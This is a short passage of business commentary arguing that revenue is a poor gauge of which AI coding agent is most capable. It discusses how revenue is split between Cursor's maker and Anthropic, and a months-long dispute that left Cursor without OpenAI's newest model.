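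Revenue is a poor measure of which agent is more capable. Codex gained users from its place in ChatGPT's sidebar, and Devin's early price of $500 a month kept many people from trying it. A company can also increase its revenue by selling below cost. Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions cover ordinary chat as well as coding, so the lab has to decide how much of each payment to credit to the agent.

When a Cursor user runs Claude, Anysphere passes part of the user's payment on to Anthropic, and both companies count that part as revenue. Anysphere's own work therefore accounts for a smaller share of Cursor's revenue than Anthropic's does of Claude Code's. A fair comparison would subtract what Anysphere pays for models, but Anysphere has not disclosed that figure.

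During its dispute with OpenAI, from September to December, Cursor's subscription lacked OpenAI's newest model, Astra, while Devin had it. The number of Cursor's heaviest users who moved to Codex or Devin in those months would show whether Astra mattered more to them than the editor, Cursor's own models or Claude. SpaceX should have these figures by week, but it has published only the combined revenue of a segment that includes Cursor, Grok, X and the computers it rents to Anthropic.
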